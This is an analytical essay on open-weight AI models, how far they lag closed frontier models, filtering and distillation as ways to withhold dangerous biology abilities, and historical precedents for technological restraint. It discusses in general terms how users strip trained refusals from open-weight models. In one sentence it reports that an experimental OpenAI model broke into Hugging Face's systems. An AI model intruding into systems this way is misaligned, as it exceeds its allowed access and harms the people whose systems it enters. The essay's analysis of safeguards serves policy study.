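In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall), Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica makes a practical version of the inevitability argument. He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting the same abilities. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were already open-weight and Chinese-built.

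Stoica is right about abilities that open-weight models already have. For abilities that only closed models have, the value of a restriction depends heavily on how long those abilities take to spread.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that discovers a danger after an open release can take down its own download page and publish a safer version, but anyone who saved the original model can keep using and sharing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore calls open releases irreversible.

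The safeguards are also easier to remove. Someone who downloads a model can run it without outside checks such as classifiers and account monitoring. The main safeguard left is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which depends on parameters the user can change. Honest users often change them, for instance to adapt a model to a minority language, but a release can't limit that freedom to honest users.

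People can download open-weight models that they don't have the hardware to run. Moonshot, a Chinese company, describes its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the release). A model that size is far too large for a home computer. But other companies host open-weight models cheaply, and smaller models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, reports that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

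### How long is the lag?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models. It counted from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

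The lag drops when a strong open-weight model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

Other groups have used different tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared a Chinese model with earlier American ones in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on another CAISI comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute covered hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks.

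| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
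| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Some of the shorter estimates probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may be why the lag looks longer on private questions. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's four-month estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled data, and an open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the old frontier in at least 5% of the recalculations. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models private, so the true frontier may be further ahead than public comparisons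 show.

These estimates are all long enough for a restriction to have some value at first, but too short for one company's restriction to keep an ability scarce for years unless open-weight developers hold back too.

### Is the lag the same in biology?

A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind in one field. Kimi K3 was about three months behind overall when it came out, but it scored 32.2% on a British and American government test of hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

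CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the type of task. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a task that involved rewriting working software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. If the same holds in biology, open-weight models may be nearly as good as closed ones at answering questions but well behind on long, practical tasks.

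The little evidence on biology fits this pattern. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and other open-weight models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tested models on longer tasks that involved analysing biological data. The strongest open-weight models often produced a workable analysis, but were less consistent than the closed ones and more often failed to deliver the required file.

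Given OpenAI's result, whatever help the Active Site and Scale AI studies of novices detected is probably available to anyone by now, because the closed models in those studies were of about the same age. Restricting today's closed models can only hold back whatever newer models add to that help.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) expects gaps in the available data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models in biology. Companies that can pay for their own experiments would have training data that nobody else can download. But dangerous help may require only a fixed level of ability, and once open-weight models reach that level, it doesn't matter how far ahead proprietary models are.

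Open-weight models may already be near a level that worries developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 is the general-release model of the same generation as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic judged able to help people with basic training make a known weapon. If Kimi's ability in biology has kept pace with its general ability, people can now download a model that gives roughly this kind of help, but nobody appears to have published a test that would settle this. Researchers could calculate the lag in biology the same way as the general lag, because SecureBio builds its Bio Capabilities Index with the same method as Epoch AI's general index.

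### Can developers remove the danger before release?

Users can undo a trained refusal, so some open-weight developers try to keep the model from learning dangerous abilities. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as often. The filtered model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

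Moonshot's decision is evidence against the idea that foreign developers will release everything regardless of what others do. The company accepted a weaker product to reduce misuse. But the result was modest, perhaps because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A good programmer can work out a lot about cyberattacks without ever having read about them. Biology may suit filtering better, because much of it consists of specific facts that nobody could deduce from first principles.

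The best-known experiment supports this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of a body of text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. The models did poorly on questions about that material but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also withstood far more retraining on the missing material than models given safeguards after training. The models had about seven billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has several hundred times as many. A much larger model might infer more of the missing material from the remaining text.

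Developers can also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training. Chan and colleagues describe a method that lowered scores on a test of such knowledge and left general ability largely intact, but they caution that a lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. A model that fails a question may still be easy to retrain, so researchers should test how well the removal holds up against retraining. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that frontier AI systems may increasingly help people restore abilities that developers had filtered out of biological design tools.

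Few developers of open-weight models have gone this far. Outside testers have obtained harmful answers from current open-weight models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the open-weight model that refused most often refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts.

Filtering also removes some knowledge that scientists need to develop vaccines or study outbreaks. If every open-weight model lacked this knowledge, these scientists would depend on closed models and on the companies that decide who may use them.

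### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer needed a lot of trial and error to get good answers. Another developer that collects enough of those answers can use them as worked examples without repeating that process. It still needs a lot of computing power, which the American government tries to limit by controlling chip exports, but it can reach a given level of capability sooner and more cheaply than the first developer did.

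The US government has accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why the model did badly at hacking. A developer using distillation can't copy answers that the stronger model refuses to give. If so, Anthropic's safeguards made a competitor's open-weight model less dangerous, even though Anthropic has no control over it.

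If a rival learns partly from the leading company's model, the leading company affects how soon the rival catches up and in which abilities. This counts against the replaceability argument, which assumes that the rival's model would arrive at the same time whatever the leading company did. The leading company can, for example, look for customers who collect answers in bulk, or limit access to its most dangerous abilities to trusted users. These measures offer limited protection, because the rival can still learn general reasoning from harmless answers and biology from published papers.

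### Should the time go to adaptation instead?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading will fail. The first developer to reach a new level of ability spends a great deal, but the cost of matching it falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. As more people become able to afford it, stopping them all would take increasingly intrusive control over computing. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to prepare. In biology, this could mean better screening of DNA orders, faster detection of outbreaks and larger stocks of protective equipment.

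Toner's argument is much stronger against permanent restrictions than temporary ones. The buffer exists only if whoever develops a capability first doesn't immediately give it to everyone. A company that publishes the weights of the most capable model in the world leaves no buffer, so anyone who wants time to adapt has a reason to support some restrictions on frontier models.

The buffer may also be too short for biology. RAND estimates that the hardest defences would take more than four years to build, but the longest lag estimate in the table is ten months. A government that starts building them when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability would finish more than three years after an open-weight model had caught up. Adaptation can still work if governments start well before a closed model shows that ability, and they have had plenty of warning from the companies' own reports.

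Adapting to a biological threat is also harder than adapting to a digital one. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. If defences can't keep up, it makes sense to spend more on delaying the threat. Toner could reply that the cost of AI will fall however hard defence is, and that we should use whatever delay we get to prepare rather than rely on one we can't sustain.

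Filtering falls between the two approaches. It restricts a dangerous ability, but the restriction stays with the model after release and doesn't require anyone to monitor computers. If it works as well in the largest models as in the small ones that O'Brien and colleagues trained, open-weight models could catch up in general but stay behind in the most dangerous parts of biology.

### The case for releasing weights

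Many supporters of open release accept that people could misuse open models, but argue that only a release's marginal risk should count against it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues develop this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), asking critics of openness to compare a model with existing technology, such as the internet, and to take account of existing defences. They found that the research available then was not enough to determine how much risk open models added.

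The argument can justify some releases and not others. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. Unless Ergo is unusually good at biology, its release gave would-be attackers little that they couldn't already download. Moonshot can't say the same about Kimi, which was ahead of every other open-weight model when it came out. Even if Claude was equally capable, that wouldn't justify releasing Kimi, because the comparison should be with what attackers can already use, and they can't get Claude's help with a weapon if its safeguards work.

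Even a model less capable than those already available can add some risk, for example if it runs on cheaper computers or refuses fewer requests. But if good open-weight alternatives already exist, blocking one more release would probably achieve very little.

Openness has substantial benefits, especially for science. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that outsiders can check an open-weight model for faults and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the parameters, which customers of a closed model don't get. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for several kinds of research on models, including comparisons between them. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers,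 without sending patients' data to another company.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to investigate with commercial American models after an experimental OpenAI model broke into its systems. Hall reports that safety restrictions stopped these models from analysing some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A biologist investigating a suspicious outbreak could run into the same problem.

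Openness also limits the power of a few companies, which is one of Stoica's main concerns. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much. It also describes users whom large companies might never serve, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal.

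Hardly any of these users need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The farmers, the broadcaster and most hospitals would lose nothing if developers filtered it out, so the general case for openness is a much better argument against banning open-weight models than against filtering. Filtering would mainly affect biologists and researchers who study misuse, and a developer could give some of them an unfiltered version under agreed conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system of this kind, in which developers decide how widely to share a model's weights based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case.

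## Have dangerous technologies been held back before?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have held back useful technologies surprisingly often. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. America, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. The Soviet government cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima one, but it was never built. Without such precedents, it would be naive to expect people to hold back AI.

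Many people at the time thought such technologies were inevitable. Maas suggests that we forget these cases because weapons that were built are well documented, while those that governments cancelled are barely recorded, if at all. When we do remember a cancelled project, we tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that its backers would have raced to finish it if it could have. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true.

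His list refutes the claim that nobody ever restrains a useful technology. It can't be used to estimate how often restraint works, because it includes only successes. It also includes cases where people weren't avoiding a danger. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it, and American drivers gave up electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine.

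A list like this can also include false successes, because violations are often secret. A list compiled in 1985 might well have included the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the Soviet Union was violating it on an enormous scale at the time.

### America gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons and limited future work to defence. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects declassified documents that show several motives. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of the programme, and the president's science advisers recommended giving it up. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use. Nixon also wanted the credit, and had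 Kissinger tell the White House staff that the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, could never have achieved this.

Much of the public anger was about the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a review of a century of treaties. Nixon stopped the use of defoliants in 1970 but let the army keep using tear gas, with restrictions. America therefore gave up weapons it wasn't using more readily than tear gas, which the army still used. It also had a substitute for biological weapons. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), an article in *Frontiers in Political Science*, notes that America, Britain and France all dropped biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence.

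The US Army destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972. The CIA cheated by secretly keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, which Senate hearings revealed in 1975. But there is no good evidence that America ever restarted a full weapons programme. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Soviet intelligence never found one, though it had strong reason to look.

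The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Britain's first draft would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

### The Soviet Union expands its programme

At the end of 1971, just before the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Many belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that posed as a civilian body. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and violated the treaty from the day it took effect.

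The Soviet decision to build a modern biological weapons programme is still secret, so Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the reasons largely from interviews with people who worked in the programme's civilian part. The Soviet Union already had an older programme, whose supporters wanted to modernise it, and a large civilian biotechnology industry that could conceal the work. Military planners thought such weapons might be decisive in a major war, and the armed forces had plenty of money for new technology. Leading biologists, whose field had fallen behind the West's, found that "playing the military card" was the best way to get funding. Everyone involved could also expect the programme to stay secret, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

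American deception may have made things worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the programme was continuing in secret, and they stopped only in mid-1971. Leitenberg says the Soviet documents now available don't show whether the deception influenced the leadership. Even so, it was foolish to do this while asking a rival to believe in American restraint.

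The Soviet programme ran for more than 14 years under the treaty before outsiders began to learn how large it was, when the director of a major facility defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it in 1992 and promised access to the military sites, but negotiations over visits collapsed. Zilinskas adds that under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that all the work was defensive.

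The Soviet biological weapons programme is very good evidence that a state can break an unverified ban for years, but weaker evidence that restraint is pointless. A race between rivals explains the programme poorly, because it began in 1928, when according to Leitenberg no other country had one, and it grew after the United States had ended its own. The United States did not restart its programme when it learned about the Soviet one. Although the Soviet Union employed thousands of weapons scientists as it collapsed, Leitenberg found that no more than a handful of Russian biologists moved to countries suspected of wanting such weapons, and none of them had worked in the programme.

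Few other states have followed the Soviet example. In the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, 3 only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. The number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force. In 2025 the American government named two countries with offensive programmes, Russia and North Korea, and had concerns about Iran and China. Even if all four have programmes, that is fewer than half the number at the peak.

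### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

Chemical disarmament had inspectors from the start. The last declared stockpile was destroyed by 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). By then, OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and America nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. America finished destroying its stockpile in 26 years, though it had been given ten.

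A country may not declare all of its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but investigators for the UN and OPCW later blamed its government for a deadly sarin attack in 2017. OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The following month, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

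Sudan is a current test of the ban on chemical weapons. In 2025 the American government accused it of using them in 2024. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that Sudan is missing from Africa's latest line-up for the OPCW's Executive Council. In November, Sudan told the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it took the allegations very seriously and a national committee had begun checking them (allAfrica, *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2026).

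Inspection didn't prevent cheating, but it gave America and Russia enough confidence to destroy arsenals that each had kept partly because of the other. Nobody can use or steal those weapons now. Syria's hidden bombs were a tiny fraction of what the treaty removed.

### Scientists who paused their own work

Scientists have sometimes restrained research they badly wanted to do. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating a hazardous microbe by accident. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American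 funder of medical research, issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the fears faded. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory admitted breaking the rules by using material the NIH hadn't yet approved. It destroyed the results and repeated the work.

The pause delayed a very valuable technology by months and shaped how people used it for years, but it was never meant to stop the technology. A voluntary pause works on people who share the worry behind it, and this one covered only accidents. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, less than a year after the Soviet government had founded Biopreparat to apply the new methods to weapons.

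In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that might make certain viruses more dangerous. Private and foreign funders could still support it. Supporters of the research argued that it helped people prepare for pandemics, while critics said it might cause one. The pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later made exceptions for ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals.

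People still argue about what the pause covered. Critics say it should have applied to work in Wuhan supported by an American grant, while the NIH maintained that this work didn't meet the definition. An executive order of May 2025 called for another halt to funding for this kind of dangerous research until a new policy was ready. Rules for AI models have the same difficulty over definitions, because someone has to decide which biology questions count as dangerous.

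The newest case is mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating it. They feared that natural defences against infection might not work against such organisms, and they asked funders not to support attempts to make them. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave it up. They thought success was at least a decade away, so we can't yet judge whether the appeal has worked. But it asked people to give up little, since no company sells mirror organisms and few careers depend on them. Restraint is probably easiest at this stage, which AI models that can answer questions about biology have already passed.

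### Did restraint work only where nobody wanted the technology?

A sceptic can explain most of this history without crediting restraint, by arguing that states gave up biological weapons because they were useless and that the treaty merely recorded this. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* largely supports this view. Most state programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use. The article argues that states willingly give up weapons that seem useless, especially if they gain diplomatic standing by doing so, and that this explains the record better than any taboo.

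The political scientist Michelle Bentley disagrees, arguing in an essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that policymakers have neglected the taboo and should build on people's revulsion at these weapons. The two explanations are hard to separate, because stigma reduces a weapon's usefulness. A government that has to hide its arsenal can't deter anyone with it, can't train openly and risks disgrace if someone finds out. The article itself treats the near-universal secrecy of these programmes as a sign that norms matter, and lists the weapons' bad reputation as one of two main reasons states have avoided them.

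The sceptical explanation also fits the other cases poorly. Nuclear weapons are extremely useful to governments, yet most governments that considered building them stopped, partly because the necessary material was scarce. Biologists badly wanted recombinant DNA and still accepted a pause. They got the technology soon afterwards, so the record suggests that people rarely give up something valuable for good. But a restriction on AI in biology can be useful without being permanent, and it doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

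If the sceptics are right that restraint works only for things powerful actors don't want, that may even help the case for narrow restrictions. Detailed help for amateurs who want to make a weapon would then be a good candidate for restraint, because governments don't want their citizens to have it and AI companies can't build a respectable business on it.

The historical record is mostly about states, so it doesn't show how many individuals would choose not to build weapons. States have territory, allies and populations to protect, and a contagious weapon might come back to harm them. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* argues that COVID-19 has probably made governments even less interested in such weapons. The risk of a weapon spreading back wouldn't deter someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. The same article argues that only apocalyptic groups would try to cause a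 pandemic, and says that exhaustive searches haven't found any such group today. But *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* quotes an estimate that the world once had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups. One of its essays, by Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, concludes that the world should influence what states want but limit what terrorists can do.

### Will new biology start a weapons race?

AI and better biotechnology might make biological weapons attractive, even if they were useless in the past. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* considers it highly unlikely that this would lead to an arms race, in which one state's programme frightens others into starting their own. Past arms races involved weapons such as battleships and missiles, which rivals could see and count. A biological programme is hidden, looks much like civilian research and usually keeps no large stockpile,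 so a rival can't tell how much it would need to match. Russia has spent a decade accusing America and others of making biological weapons, and no country appears to have responded by starting a programme.

The article's main evidence is that biology has advanced enormously while the number of known state programmes has stayed low. It concludes that "capabilities are not being translated into intent". This is a fair answer to technological determinism, the claim that new technology automatically creates new weapons. But the article also says that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert programmes, and that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one. The low count of known programmes could therefore mean either that few states were interested or that several were hiding their work well.

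In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find similar determinism in predictions about AI. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that machines would inevitably transform humanity, though nobody could yet predict how. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later drew a curve of accelerating progress that begins with the Big Bang and leads to human and machine intelligence merging in the 2040s. Fisher and Severini argue that such forecasts depend on assumptions about history that no experiment can test. Sceptics' forecasts are no more reliable. The forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72% of the population, but in America it is now about 92%.

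These curves have another weakness, related to Maas's argument. A graph of computing power leaves out cancelled projects because it records only what people built, so extending the line assumes that people will keep choosing to build. Fisher and Severini add that the belief that human-level AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If it does become inevitable, they argue, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to get there first.

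Their argument is about whether AI will transform society. It is much stronger against sweeping claims about destiny than against the claim that open-weight models will match today's closed ones within a year. Someone who doubts the Big Bang curve can still accept that forecast, because it rests on recent measurements of a gap of a few months.

### Does AI have what helped restraint succeed?

No single feature was present in every case.

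| Restraint | Value of what people gave up | Who could do it | Stigma | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Low, at least for nuclear powers | States with a large research base | Strong | None in the treaty |
| Chemical stockpiles, from 1997 | Falling, but not zero | Many states | Strong | Declarations and inspections |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Very high | A small community of laboratories | Weak | Colleagues, then funders |
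| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 to 2017 | Disputed | Specialist laboratories | Disputed | Conditions on grants |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Low so far | Nobody yet | Growing | Few so far |

AI as a whole most resembles recombinant DNA, because almost everyone wants it. Maas admits that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of uncertain work before it earned anything, whereas AI companies can sell each model along the way. There is therefore little hope, judging from history, of persuading people to abandon AI. AI help with making weapons is much closer to the biological weapons of 1969, since most people with power have little use for it. But a model's dangerous knowledge overlaps with medical knowledge that nobody will give up easily.

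AI resembles early recombinant DNA research in having few capable actors, but only at the frontier. Berg could reach most of the relevant laboratories with a letter, and the leading AI companies would be about as easy to reach. But once a model's weights are public, thousands of people can alter it, and many of them have no funder or colleagues to answer to. The recombinant DNA pause had to hold for less than a year before rules replaced it. An agreement among today's AI companies might hold that long too, but that would help only if governments used the time as well as the biologists did.

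Maas thinks public aversion to AI is weaker than the aversion that helped end some earlier technologies. The stigma of biological weapons can still carry over to a company whose product helps someone make one. That risk gives well-known companies a reason to keep their safeguards even when a competitor drops its own. It has much less effect on an anonymous person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and shares the result.

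The political scientist Tristan Volpe places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military work are closely connected and difficult to tell apart. AI has both problems, but a promise about a public AI model is easier to check than the promise the Soviet Union made in 1972. Inspectors visiting Biopreparat would have had to work out what a laboratory was for, and even intrusive visits might have missed the answer. With a model that is on sale, an outside tester can ask for dangerous help and see whether it provides any. A model that a government keeps for its own use would be as hard to inspect as Biopreparat was.

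## What can AI developers restrict, and what happens when they do?

The leading developers of closed models follow much the same steps to restrict them. They test a new model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, the level at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, they choose restrictions before releasing it.

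The mildest restriction is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Companies can add a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, including answers the main model would have given. Staff can also watch accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban the people responsible, though by then those users may already have received some help. Under trusted access, the company checks customers before they can use sensitive abilities. A company can also delay a model's release to everyone.

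All of this depends on the tests. If they underestimate a model's abilities, the company won't reach the point of choosing restrictions. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize a release, but the company still writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

### Acting on doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that the threshold for these protections is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, and called its decision "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*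 (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out this ability, given the model's rising scores. The new classifiers blocked only a narrow class of information, and at first Anthropic used them only on the Opus 4 family.

A company that restricts models before it has proof of danger will sometimes restrict a harmless one, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. In 2025, restricting a harmless model would have done little harm, because few honest people need the information that the classifiers blocked. Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to more skilled users. It writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with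 safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. If these safeguards turn out to be unnecessary, they will have hindered many more scientists than the 2025 restrictions did.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts create highly dangerous new ones. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports that OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that its models were approaching "High". OpenAI applied the "High" safeguards to its ChatGPT agent a few months later. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has a similar threshold for models that could help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm.

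The thresholds sound alike, but two companies could reach different verdicts on the same model because each chooses its own tests and baseline. OpenAI's "High" level compares a model with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, but a model can count as "High" even if it offers little that people can't already get from a competitor.

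Outsiders find it hard to check these verdicts. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that nobody outside the company can see the tests it uses to justify its restrictions. The biologist examined a biology benchmark that Anthropic does share and reported several mistakes, including a question about a human organ that used data from mice. Errors in a research benchmark don't show that the separate safety tests are bad, and Anthropic has a good reason not to publish questions about weapons. Letting independent experts inspect the tests in private would answer the complaint better than publishing them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models.

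### One model, two products

Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. This lets Anthropic make Fable's biology filters strict while still giving some scientists access to the model's full abilities.

It can also leave honest people without access to Mythos. A biologist at a large institute may get it, but a student, an independent researcher or a small company that has no time to apply has to use Fable. For some biology questions, Fable may be less useful to them than a weaker model with looser filters. How much this matters depends on how quickly and fairly the developer handles applications, and on how often Fable refuses ordinary questions.

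### What Anthropic found on its own platform

The main public evidence on how these safeguards work in practice is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of its five biological cases concerned research on viruses, and the other two concerned toxins. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. All of them were using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it.

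None of the five used Fable or Mythos, so the cases can't show how well Anthropic's strictest safeguards work. They also include only people Anthropic caught.

Separately, the company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the total is not a count of weapons projects. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company didn't say how many.

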